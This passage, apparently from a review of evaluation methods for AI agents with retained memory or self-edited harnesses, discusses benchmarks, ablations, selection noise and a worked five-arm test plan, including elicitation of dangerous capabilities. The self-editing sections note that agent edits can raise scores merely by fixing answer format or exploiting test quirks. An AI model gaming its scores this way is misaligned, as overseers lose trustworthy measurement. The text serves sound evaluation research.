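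With retained state, GLM-5.1 rose from 0.53 to 0.90 on update tasks, but only from 0.44 to 0.53 on procedures. A model can't know from its training that an invented project's freeze date has moved, so an agent without retained state can't complete that part of the task. A large gap on such tasks shows that the agent's store works, which matters to a user, but it is little evidence that the agent has become better at solving problems. The procedures are most similar to the skills in earlier sections, and their gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.19.

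All seven models scored highest on information gathering without retained state, but retaining state raised their scores there by only 0.05 to 0.11. These results don't support Xue and colleagues' suggestion that retained experience helps a model most where it is already strong.

Two models can also rank differently with and without retained state. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.02 higher than GPT-5.4 with state off but 0.09 lower with it on. Averages also hide losses. With MiniMax-M2.7 in Hermes, retained state lowered the score in 6 of the 26 families.

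### Checking how the agent used its store

A positive gap doesn't show how the agent benefited. PAST-Bench therefore also computes a mechanism-evidence score from the saved artefacts and the record of the agent's actions. It is the average of five parts, each between 0 and 1:

- write precision: whether the agent saved the expected content during learning,
- recall accuracy: how correct its later answers were, counting only episodes in which it consulted the expected store,
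- update correctness: whether it replaced old information and answered correctly,
- retention: its score on more distant evaluation tasks divided by its score on closer ones, up to a maximum of 1,
- cleanliness: 1 minus the share of saved entries that were irrelevant.

The table compares five frameworks, all running MiniMax-M2.7.

| Framework | Memory | Procedures | Information | Update | Overall gap | Mechanism evidence |
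| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nanobot | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| Hermes | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Hermes+ | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Hermes and nanobot have the same overall gap of 0.13, but Hermes scores 0.64 on mechanism evidence and nanobot scores 0.57. Hermes gained on all four capabilities. Most of nanobot's gain came from update tasks, and its records did not consistently show it saving the relevant information and reading it back later.

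Nanobot's gain could still be real, because the score rewards an expected route and an agent might store a correction somewhere the benchmark's designers did not anticipate. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and propose accepting several routes in future. As with the searches of LEGO-Prover's logs, a tester can use the score to check whether an explanation fits the record, but not whether the gain would vanish without the artefact.

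Xue and colleagues describe a score of 0 as the complete absence of the expected route, but an agent that saves nothing could score above 0. If it does equally well on close and distant tasks, it gets full marks for retention. If the scorer also treats an empty store as clean, the agent gets full marks for that too, and its overall score is at least 0.4.

### A larger gap without a higher score

Hermes+ adds five mechanisms to Hermes. It consults its memory before planning, labels facts as current or superseded, ranks its saved procedures, blocks certain answers until the agent has looked something up, and saves corrections at the end of each session. In the Phoenix family, retained state lowered Hermes's score by 0.08 but raised Hermes+'s score by 0.49.

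The overall improvement is much less certain. Over three runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the gap was 0.13 for Hermes and 0.15 for Hermes+, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06. Xue and colleagues note that the 0.02 difference is smaller than this run-to-run variation. They see a clearer gain on update tasks, where the gap rose from 0.12 to 0.24. But the standard deviation there also rose, from 0.01 to 0.09, and a t-test on these figures gives p ≈ 0.15.

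A gap can also grow because the score without retained state falls. The table's scores without retained state are calculated from the other two columns.

| System | State off | State on | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Hermes with only the look-up rule added | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Hermes+ | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

With state on, Hermes+ scored no higher than Hermes. The version with the look-up rule had the largest gap between its scores with and without state, but it did worse than Hermes in both conditions. A rule that makes an agent search its memory may well hurt the agent when that memory is unavailable. Anyone comparing two systems by their gaps therefore also needs both scores for each system.

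Xue and colleagues designed the five mechanisms after studying failures on the same benchmark, so these results are not a held-out test of the design. With four other models, the change in the gap ranged from −0.02 to +0.02. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes+ used about 2.5 times as many tokens per episode as Hermes.

### Removing the text or changing what it says

Switching off retained state removes both its content and its presence in the prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Removing the short lessons from ReasoningBank, one of the systems they tested, lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But garbling the lessons, replacing them with unrelated advice or substituting meaningless symbols made little difference, and success sometimes rose slightly.

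An on/off test of ReasoningBank would have shown a benefit, and a tester could easily have credited it to the lessons' content. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave agents full records of successful attempts, swapping in irrelevant records usually seriously hurt their performance. The content of short lessons can matter too, as the harmful `complete_task` rule in the ACE playbooks showed. This objection has little force for a fact such as the Phoenix date, because meaningless symbols can't supply the date, but it matters more for procedures.

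Xue and colleagues propose deleting, replacing or corrupting individual artefacts as a stronger test. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which agents spent 30 hours exploring a world with blocks and rocks and taking notes. One agent's notes included a technique for making new blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of it from that agent's memory files, the average number of towers the agent built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. The world starts with enough blocks for exactly two towers, so the agent lost only the towers that the technique had made possible. The comparison used five runs per goal with this agent, but it links a specific note to a specific ability far more directly than a comparison of performance with all retained state and with none can.

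### Six frozen copies of the same store

PAST-Bench tests retained state after learning, while *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, published in September 2026, tracks it through a series of updates. The latter paper's benchmark, EvoPathBench, places agents in a simulated market based partly on real trading data. Agents are scored on their investment return minus penalties for breaking risk limits.

Each agent goes through five learning episodes and may update its memory or skills after each one. PAST-Bench saves a snapshot before the first episode and after every update, which gives six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅. It tests a read-only copy of each snapshot on held-out episodes, so testing the agent at K₂ can't affect what it knows at K₃.

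At each checkpoint, the study compares the agent with a baseline agent that never updates anything, and with itself when its artefacts are switched off. The two comparisons can give different results. A method called Reflection, which stores a lesson after an episode, beat the baseline by 0.17 on held-out episodes similar to its training and by 0.16 on less similar ones, but switching off its lessons lowered its score by only 0.015. The lessons therefore account for little of its lead, which may have been due to chance.

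### Forgetting

Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on a kind of task at every checkpoint, while another rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls back to 0.5. Both get the same score on a test at the end, although only the second learned something useful, which it then lost.

To look for such losses, EvoPathBench gives the agent two episodes of one kind, followed by three unrelated ones. It tests the first ability at K₂ and again at K₅, and defines the loss as

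L = max(0, Y₂ − Y₅),

where Y₂ and Y₅ are the two scores. This loss is positive on average even if nothing has changed. If chance differences between two tests follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average loss is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The baseline agent, which stored nothing and so had nothing to forget, scored lower at K₅ in 23.6 per cent of cases and had an average loss of 0.93. The researchers subtract this baseline loss from the others.

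SkillOpt, a method that makes small edits to a skill document, declined in 20.8 per cent of cases, and its average loss was 1.45. It declined less often than the baseline appeared to, but its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 in the worst tenth of cases, against 7.5 for the baseline. SkillBoost, which chooses among several rewritten skill documents, improved by 0.86 on average between the two checkpoints but still declined in 21.3 per cent of cases.

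*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests measuring retention as the share that remains of an agent's original gain over an agent with an empty memory. If notes add 20 points straight after learning and 5 points after ten unrelated tasks, the agent has retained a quarter of the gain. The survey reports this share only when the original gain was positive, because an agent can't forget what it never learned. It also lists four ways retention can fail: the store loses the information, the agent doesn't retrieve it, the agent retrieves it but doesn't use it, or using it doesn't improve the result. For example, a note can still be on disk but stop helping because newer notes rank above it in search results.

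### Rules that have gone out of date

EvoPathBench also changes the rules of the market. The agent learns under one rule for three episodes, then sees two episodes with the rule reversed. The researchers test it on the same held-out episode under the new rule at K₃, K₄ and K₅. The table gives scores relative to the baseline agent.

| Method | Before seeing the change (K₃) | After one episode (K₄) | After two episodes (K₅) |
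| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.63 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| SkillOpt | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| SkillBoost | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| SkillGrad | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

SkillBoost ended level with the baseline at K₅, but its stored skills still seem to have affected its results. The earlier scores suggest that an outdated rule first did harm, that one new episode helped correct it, and that the next update undid the correction. Single-Evidence Memory, which stores a rule after a single episode, improved by 0.72, but mostly because it started so far behind.

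These curves illustrate what checkpoints can reveal, but they don't establish how the methods behave. None of the revision effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate check, the researchers tested one frozen SkillBoost snapshot 50 times on the same episode. Its average lead over the baseline was 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and it fell behind in 14 per cent of runs. A small dip between two checkpoints may therefore be noise, but testing every snapshot repeatedly takes a lot of compute. The main experiments used 1.84 billion tokens, of which only 6 per cent went directly to writing or revising artefacts.

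Protection against forgetting can also keep an outdated rule in place. In one case, SkillBoost rejected a new skill document that raised the score on the changed market by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9, because its acceptance rule limits how many earlier tasks may get worse. Some of those tasks still rewarded the outdated rule, so a lower score on them could indicate successful adaptation.

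Agents can score higher with retained state than without it even when that state is outdated. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents faced final tasks that needed information from an earlier task, and without that information they succeeded in only 3 to 10 per cent of cases. Experience that included an outdated way of using a tool still helped, but much less than valid experience. As the number of earlier tasks in the conversation rose from one to three to ten, success with outdated experience fell from 46 to 33 to 26 per cent, while agents with valid experience stayed at 97 to 100 per cent. Agents that kept notes instead lost less, perhaps partly because they checked the documentation more often. A tester who compares only state on with state off would miss most of this damage. Adding a third condition with correct, current stored information would reveal it.

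## The Darwin Gödel Machine and later systems: agents that edit their own code and prompts

In earlier sections, the harness that passed stored material to the model mostly stayed the same. An agent that can write code can also rewrite its harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents do this by trial and error. (This is a different team from the Zhang, Hu and colleagues who introduced ACE.) The first agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and its best descendant solved 50 per cent. The underlying model did not change, so the rise came from changes to the harness, from the way the system selected the best agent, or from both.

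### An archive of agents that edit themselves

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about a language-model agent in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this one, and repeats the following steps 80 times:

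1. Pick a parent from the archive. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Use the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts to propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Score the new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then on more tasks if it can. On SWE-bench, agents that pass this check attempt 60 tasks in all, and the strongest attempt 200.
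5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents can't change the archive or the rules for choosing parents. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the self-editing and for attempting SWE-bench tasks. For a second benchmark, Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, they used OpenAI's o3-mini.

The agents improved their tools, for example by adding ways to view a range of lines and to replace a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best one. This takes extra computation, which a compute-matched baseline would control for but the comparison with the first agent does not. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent therefore combines the effects of better tools and more attempts.

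On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the first agent scored 14.0 per cent and the winner 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then tested both agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent. The first agent's score hardly changed, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it, but the winner's score fell by 7 points. Such a drop is typical when a search selects an agent that was lucky on its selection tasks or that fits them unusually well. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the winner's score on the remaining ones was probably a little below 30.7 per cent.

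### Two ablations, one run each

Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions of the system, each with one part removed. In the *fixed-editor* version, the first agent makes all the edits, so improvements to later agents can't improve the editing. In the *no-archive* version, each edit builds on the latest agent that still works. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of these runs. The table shows the best SWE-bench score in each run.

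| Version | Best score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| First agent | 20 |
| No archive | 23 |
| Fixed editor | 39 |
| Full system | 50 |

In the no-archive run, 80 rounds of self-editing achieved almost nothing, so repeated self-editing is unlikely to be enough by itself. But that run kept the latest working agent whatever its score, so it lacked selection for performance as well as an archive. The result therefore doesn't establish that the system needs a varied archive. Testing a version that kept only its best agent so far would separate the effect of selection from the effect of a varied archive.

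The fixed-editor run reached 39 per cent, so 19 of the 30 points don't require agents that become better at editing themselves. The other 11 may reflect a benefit of self-editing, or chance. In simulations that He based on these runs, 90 per cent of best scores fell between 37 and 65 per cent for the full system and between 31 and 59 per cent for the fixed editor. These ranges overlap too much for one run of each to show whether self-editing helped.

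In the logs, the two versions differ in how often an attempted edit produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts did so when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 per cent. The first agent's success rate fell as the agents it edited became less like it. But among edits that worked, those made by stronger agents did not raise the score more, so self-editing seems to have given the search more candidates rather than better ones.

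### Other models, other benchmarks

The next table shows how the evolved harness performed outside the conditions of its search.

| Test | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, model changed to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

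The first two rows show that the harness also works with models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could still fit the SWE-bench tasks too closely, because those rows use the same benchmark.

The third row is the best evidence that the edits are useful more generally. That search used no Polyglot tasks, so neither stored answers nor a lucky selection score can explain a gain of almost 15 points. The result is close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Extra attempts could still explain the gain, since they would help on either benchmark.

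Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. If the score of 24.5 per cent comes from 200 tasks, as the scores in the first two rows do, the gain is nine tasks and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Python tasks only. The resulting agent did about as well on other programming languages as an agent evolved on all of them.

### The best of 50 useless edits

The luck that inflated the winning prompts in Hu and Tang's loops matters more when a system tries dozens of edits. Imagine 50 edits that change nothing of importance. Every edited agent has a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the tester scores each one on 60 tasks. If each attempt is like an independent coin toss, a score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the largest of 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best edit will therefore appear to score about

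50 + 2.25 × 6.5 ≈ 64.5 per cent,

which is 39 tasks solved instead of 30. The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of edits and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Edits without effect | Best score on 60 tasks (%) | Best score on 200 tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 50 | 65 | 58 |
| 200 | 68 | 60 |

A fresh set of tasks removes the illusion. Write the score of edit *j* as

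sⱼ = μ + εⱼ,

where μ is the true success rate and εⱼ is luck. Choosing the highest score means choosing the largest εⱼ, which averages 14.5 points in this example. On new tasks, the winner scores μ + ε′. The new luck ε′ had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero, and the expected score falls back to 50 per cent.

A fresh test on 60 tasks will still vary by 6.5 points in either direction. It also works only once, because a tester who tries ten finalists on the fresh tasks and reports the best is selecting again, which in this example would add about 10 points of luck. Repeating the original 60 tasks is a weaker check. It removes the luck of particular attempts, but not the advantage of an edit that fits those tasks, such as a rule that exploits a quirk of one test.

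Real scores are often less noisy than coin tosses when every agent attempts the same tasks, because agents nearly always solve some of them and nearly always fail others. He estimates the noise in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scores from the no-archive run, where the change from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If none of those edits had any effect, a single score would have a standard deviation of 3.3/√2 = 2.3 points. The full run produced about 40 working agents, so luck alone would make the best score about 5 points too high, which is too little to explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

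### Selection among edits that do have effects

Selection can also raise the true score, even if the agents have no idea which edits will help. In the full run, an edit changed the score by only 1.1 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 7.2. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. Removing the estimated noise leaves a real spread of

√(7.2² − 3.3²) = 6.4 points.

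He simulated a system whose edits had this spread and an average effect of zero. Agents with helpful edits had many more descendants than those with harmful ones, and the median best score was 51 per cent, compared with the observed 50. He describes this only as a check on whether selection alone is sufficient to produce such a score, because he took the simulation's settings from the runs it was meant to reproduce. It doesn't show that the real edits averaged zero.

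Unlike in the coin-toss example, the agent that wins this kind of selection has kept a series of edits that work, so its advantage should carry over to new tasks, as it did on Polyglot. But its final score is weak evidence of whether a model can tell what is wrong with its own harness.

The logs allow a more direct test, because the system usually picks at random which failed task to learn from. OpenAI's o1 reads the record of that task, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes an improvement. A coding agent then implements the proposal without seeing the failure. If the failure guided the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

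Seeing the parent's failure on a chosen task did not make the edit more likely to fix that task. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 8.3 per cent of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the difference (chosen minus other) runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points. The test had roughly a 90 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point increase in the repair rate.

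The feedback could still be useful. The system tells o1 to propose general improvements, and an edit that fixes every kind of failure equally would show no difference in this test. For example, early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures all led to a proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of whole files.

### Blank spaces as a test edit

He then let two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, revise their own instructions for six kinds of reasoning question. In the main experiment, three separate sets of questions had different jobs:

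- 180 *diagnosis* questions supplied the failures that the model saw before it revised its instructions.
- 180 *selection* questions decided which revisions to keep, in the procedures that made such a choice.
- 240 *test* questions measured the result and played no part in writing or choosing a revision.

To measure noise, He made ten copies of each set of starting instructions that differed only in whitespace. These *null edits* should make no difference to the score. They were necessary because the models always chose their most likely next token, so repeating an identical prompt gave almost identical results and didn't show how sensitive the score was to wording.

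On the test questions, the null edits changed Qwen's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 points and Phi's by −1.7 to +4.2. A system that kept the best of these copies would have recorded a 4.2-point gain for Phi from blank space. A 4-point gain for Phi from a single revision is therefore weak evidence of improvement, although an average over many revisions can establish a smaller effect.

In the study, failure feedback sometimes directed an edit. Qwen repaired a failed question 20 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another failure of the same kind. For Phi, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. But repairing the failed question did not reliably raise accuracy on the test questions.

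Whether the instructions contained a real mistake seems to have mattered more. In half of the experiment, He planted a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which cut Qwen's accuracy on the arithmetic diagnosis questions from 90 to 10 per cent. The table gives the average change in Qwen's test accuracy, in percentage points, after a series of revisions. GEPA is an existing method for optimizing prompts.

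| Procedure | Instructions with the planted rule | Clean instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite everything, eight steps | +14.5 | +0.4 |
| Rewrite one part, eight steps | +13.3 | +0.6 |
| GEPA | +14.4 | −0.3 |

Arithmetic makes up a sixth of the questions, so recovering 80 points there would raise the total by about 13 points. Therefore, nearly all of the gain in the first column comes from removing one bad rule. The changes in the second column are within the range of Qwen's null edits.

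An earlier experiment in the same study shows how an edit can change the score without changing the reasoning much. In that experiment, Qwen could also rewrite the line that set the length and format of its answers. When it revised clean instructions, it often corrected its answer to the question that had prompted the revision, but its accuracy over all questions fell by 19 points. More than half of the newly wrong responses failed because of their form. Some ran out of space before reaching an answer, and others put the answer where the scoring program didn't check. A self-edit could likewise raise a score just by fixing the format. For the main experiment, He moved the format rules into a part of the prompt that the model couldn't edit.

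### A memory layer with neutral content

A self-edited memory system adds new mechanisms as well as new lessons. Recuris, the system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, keeps a list of goals, retrieves skills at set moments, and marks a goal as done only when the environment's response confirms it. Another agent studies failed runs and edits these parts. On retail customer-service tasks, the full system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 58.3 to 76.1 per cent.

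Some of this gain may not depend on anything Recuris learned. When the model drafts an action that would change a record, Recuris holds the action back, shows the model a relevant skill, and has it draft the action again. Redrafting gives the model a second chance to correct a mistake, whatever the skill contains.

A tester can measure that effect by running the same machinery with *neutral starting content*, which contains no lessons from earlier tasks. The total then splits into two parts:

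evolved − none = (neutral − none) + (evolved − neutral).

If the agent alone scored 58 per cent, the layer with neutral content 66 and the layer with evolved content 76, the machinery would have contributed 8 points and the lessons 10. (The middle figure is invented.)

Recuris accepts an edit only if it repairs the tasks that prompted it and does no harm on a separate development set. Because the development tasks are used to select edits, they no longer count as held-out, even if the model that writes the edits has never seen them.

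### Switching off the skill writer

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that attempt the same research task 50 or 100 times and receive a score after each attempt. Some tasks were machine-learning competitions, and others required fast code for graphics processors. A *skill writer* may record lessons after an attempt, and a *skill picker* chooses which lessons to include in the next attempt's prompt.

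In one ablation, Tam and colleagues disabled both. Over three models and two benchmarks, the agent that could only add skills to its library did 2.1 per cent better on average than the agent without a library. This is a relative gain, so a score of 80 would rise to about 81.7. Deleting any skill that the picker had not chosen for five attempts in a row added another 4.1 per cent.

The library may have had little effect because both versions could still see their most recent attempts in full, so the skills added only what this history left out. Condensing every past attempt into a short entry that the agent could reopen helped more, by 8.6 per cent. The open model gpt-oss-120b used the library more than gpt-6-sol did, picking six or seven skills per attempt compared with about one every two attempts.

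Tam and colleagues give no interval for the 2.1 per cent, so it may be indistinguishable from zero. They also emptied the library before each new task, so the result covers only lessons from earlier attempts at the same task. A library that carried over to other tasks might have a larger or smaller effect.

### A confirmation run before keeping an edit

The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) edits the parameters of its own model instead of its code or prompt. These edits are not self-written artefacts in the sense used here, but the procedure for accepting them would work equally well for edits to a harness.

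The agent, built on Qwen3.5-27B, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld. In the intervals between periods of work, which Fan and colleagues call nights, it searches its records for a weakness and tests edits. Each test compares the edited model with the current one on the same practice tasks and random seeds. The system labels any difference smaller than two standard errors as noise. When the agent selects an edit to keep, it may request one *confirmation run*, a new comparison on 256 practice tasks that it could not use earlier that night.

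The agent kept one edit in four nights, a change to one part of the network that made its replies shorter. It had noticed that about a third of its steps ended without an action because its reply hit the 512-token limit. The share of steps without an action fell by 6.3 percentage points in the confirmation run and by 6.4 points on separate held-out tasks, where the share of completed tasks rose from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent. The similar size of the two drops suggests that the confirmation run had removed most of the luck from the selection.

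On the fourth night, another edit appeared to raise the number of tasks completed in the agent's own tests, though never by more than two standard errors. The confirmation run showed no improvement, and the agent withdrew the edit. A system that accepted every promising result without such a run might have kept it.

Fan and colleagues describe the results as continual self-improvement over several rounds, but the agent improved in only one round and then kept that gain on later nights. If the system drew later confirmation tasks from the same reserve for many nights, that reserve would also gradually become a selection set.

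### Comparing models in an edited harness

The edit the agent kept addresses the harness's limit on reply length. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, fewer replies would be cut off and the edit might help much less. The limit also affects comparisons between models. Before any edits, the 27-billion-parameter model wasted 34.5 per cent of its steps and completed 46.1 per cent of its practice tasks, while the 9-billion-parameter version wasted 18.8 per cent and completed 35.9 per cent. A higher limit would probably help the larger model more and widen its lead.

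A harness that an agent has rewritten can change such comparisons much more. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests, o3-mini was 4 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first agent's harness, but Claude was 26.5 points ahead in the evolved one. The 4-point lead is eight tasks out of 200 and could be chance, but a swing of 30 points is too large to be explained that way.

Giving both models the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison. Another Claude model wrote the evolved harness, and that model's test scores determined which edits were kept. The harness's tools and workflow may suit Claude models better than o3-mini, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be better at using any advanced harness. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the search with o3-mini as both editor and test subject, then test both models in the resulting harness.

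The distortion is worse when only one model has the edited harness, as it was when only one model had a folder of notes. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 points when neither model had Recuris and by 12 when both did. When only GPT-5.6 Sol had Recuris, it scored 76.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 72.4.

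## A test plan that separates a fresh run from one with earlier material

The ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the retail tasks depended on which of them had Recuris. A tester therefore has to decide what the test should measure before choosing which runs to pay for.

### Which comparison each claim needs

| Claim | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| One model is more capable than another | Fresh runs of both models, with the same harness, tasks and budget |
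| A system learns something that transfers | Frozen artefacts against a fresh agent with placebo text and the same total compute, on held-out tasks |
| A deployed system will solve a certain share of its tasks | The artefacts, harness and budget in service, on a sample of the tasks it will meet |

A ranking can also compare two models after they have gained experience, for example after 200 tasks. Each model then has to write its own artefacts from the same 200 tasks by the same procedure, and repeat this several times. Giving both models the same playbook would test how well they use it, and that playbook may favour the model that wrote it.

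### Fresh or carry-over by default

Readers will use a published score to support claims the tester did not anticipate, so it matters whether testers use fresh runs by default. The argument for doing so is that fresh runs have no history to describe, so two laboratories can compare results without knowing which tasks each agent had seen, in what order, or which notes remained.

The case for carry-over runs is that many deployed agents keep notes. *Momento* (2026), a benchmark of multi-session tasks, criticises existing benchmarks for leaving out what real deployments carry from one session to the next. Anthropic's advice that the tested agent should work roughly like the production one also supports carry-over runs.

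Testing only fresh runs can also understate what a system can do, which is a serious error when the ability is dangerous. In March 2024, METR published guidelines on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. The aim was to estimate what a model could do after plausible later improvements, since users may try many prompts and tools, and a thief could modify a stolen model. METR advised testers to use the best available harness and, if they had several versions of an agent, the one that scored highest. If that version keeps notes, testing only fresh runs goes against this advice.

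METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and released the whole collection as a beta, version 0.1. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later wrote a checklist with a similar purpose. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds requirements for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage.

METR's guidelines also suggest how to sort an agent's notes. Under them, evaluators fix failures that could be prevented by adding a few generally useful facts to the prompt, such as how the agent's tools work, and count failures that only a task-specific hint would prevent as real limitations. By that standard, an estimate of the model's abilities should include the effect of a self-written note on a tool's syntax but not that of a note with the solution to task 17. Many notes fall in between, and METR acknowledges that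 its approach overestimates a model if evaluators wrongly excuse real failures.

Fresh runs are the better default for ranking models. If an agent keeps notes when deployed, the tester should publish its scores both with and without them. When estimating the upper limit of a dangerous ability, the tester shouldn't assume that either version will score higher, because some ACE playbooks lowered success by more than 50 points. The tester should try both versions on development tasks, pick the better one, and score it on separate test tasks.

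### Five arms

In this invented example, a tester wants to know whether a coding agent that keeps a playbook learns. The tester randomly divides 400 tasks into 200 growth tasks and 200 held-out tasks, keeping near-duplicates in the same group. The agent works through the growth tasks once and writes its playbook, which the tester then freezes. The test then has five arms.

| Arm | What the agent gets | Test tasks | Tokens per task in the test | Success (%) |
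| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing from earlier runs | Held-out | 100,000 | 40 |
| B | Nothing from earlier runs, but more compute | Held-out | 400,000 | 47 |
| C | As B, plus placebo text | Held-out | 400,000 | 46 |
| D | The frozen playbook | Held-out | 200,000 | 53 |
| E | The same playbook | Growth | 200,000 | 66 |

B, C and D have the same total compute. Writing the playbook took 40 million tokens, or 200,000 for each of the 200 held-out tasks. D uses another 200,000 on each task during the test, for a total of 400,000 per task.

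B needs a sensible way to use its larger budget, such as attempting each task up to four times and choosing an answer with tests it writes itself. Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that an agent may retry only on a signal it would also have in service. If the benchmark's grader chose the best of four independent attempts, the score would be 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 per cent. Real attempts tend to fail together, so the true score would be lower, but it would still include help from the grader.

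A tester who ran only A and E would report a gain of 26 points. The other arms split it:

E − A = (E − D) + (D − C) + (C − A)

66 − 40 = 13 + 7 + 6.

Half of the gain, 13 points, appears only on the tasks the agent used to write its playbook. Extra compute added 7 points (B − A) and the placebo text took away 1 (C − B), so another 6 points come from things any agent could have had. The remaining 7 points are the evidence that the playbook's content helps on new tasks, beyond what the same compute would achieve without it.

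The deployed system's success rate depends on how much of its work repeats. If 30 per cent of its tasks are ones the agent has already worked on and the rest resemble the held-out tasks, the forecast is

0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 53 = 57 per cent.

### What the split assumes

E and D use different tasks, so the 13-point difference is meaningful only if the two sets are equally hard. Random division makes this likely, and fresh runs on both sets check it. Suppose the fresh agent scores 45 per cent on the growth tasks and 40 per cent on the held-out ones. The playbook adds 66 − 45 = 21 points on the growth tasks and 53 − 40 = 13 on the held-out ones, so the task-specific part is 8 points instead of 13. This check is noisy, because the difference between the two fresh scores has a standard error of up to 4.9 points with one run per task, or 2.8 with three.

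**The order of comparison.** The split adds compute first and the playbook's content second. To reverse the order, the tester could run the playbook with A's budget of 100,000 tokens per task. If that agent scored 51 per cent, the playbook would get credit for 11 points (51 − 40) and the additional compute in D for only 2 (53 − 51). The total would still be 13, but the shares would differ because the agent can solve some tasks with either the playbook or the extra attempts. Jarmak makes the same point about ablations in general, that each result holds only for the configuration from which the tester removed the part.

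The fresh agent's token budget depends on how many later tasks will use the playbook. The example divides the tokens used to write the playbook across 200 tasks, which gives the fresh agent 400,000 tokens per task. If a company will use the playbook on 2,000 tasks, the writing adds only 20,000 tokens per task, so a fair fresh agent would get 220,000 and would probably score below 47 per cent. The tester should state the number of tasks in advance, since a large enough number makes the tokens used to write almost any playbook look small.

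**Budget size.** Extra compute may help one model much more than another. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps changes how capable agents appear. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25 per cent across seven benchmarks, and newer models benefited most. METR (2026) suggests, in a note on metrics, that a raw score is enough when further spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the metric must account for spending. Running B at two or three budgets would show how much the score depends on spending.

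The fresh run and the run with earlier material should differ only in that material. Jarmak once planned a comparison in which one arm changed the code repository before the agent saw it and the other did not, but rejected it because the agents would have faced different problems under the same task names. A test of earlier material has the same flaw if installing a library of skills also updates the agent's tools.

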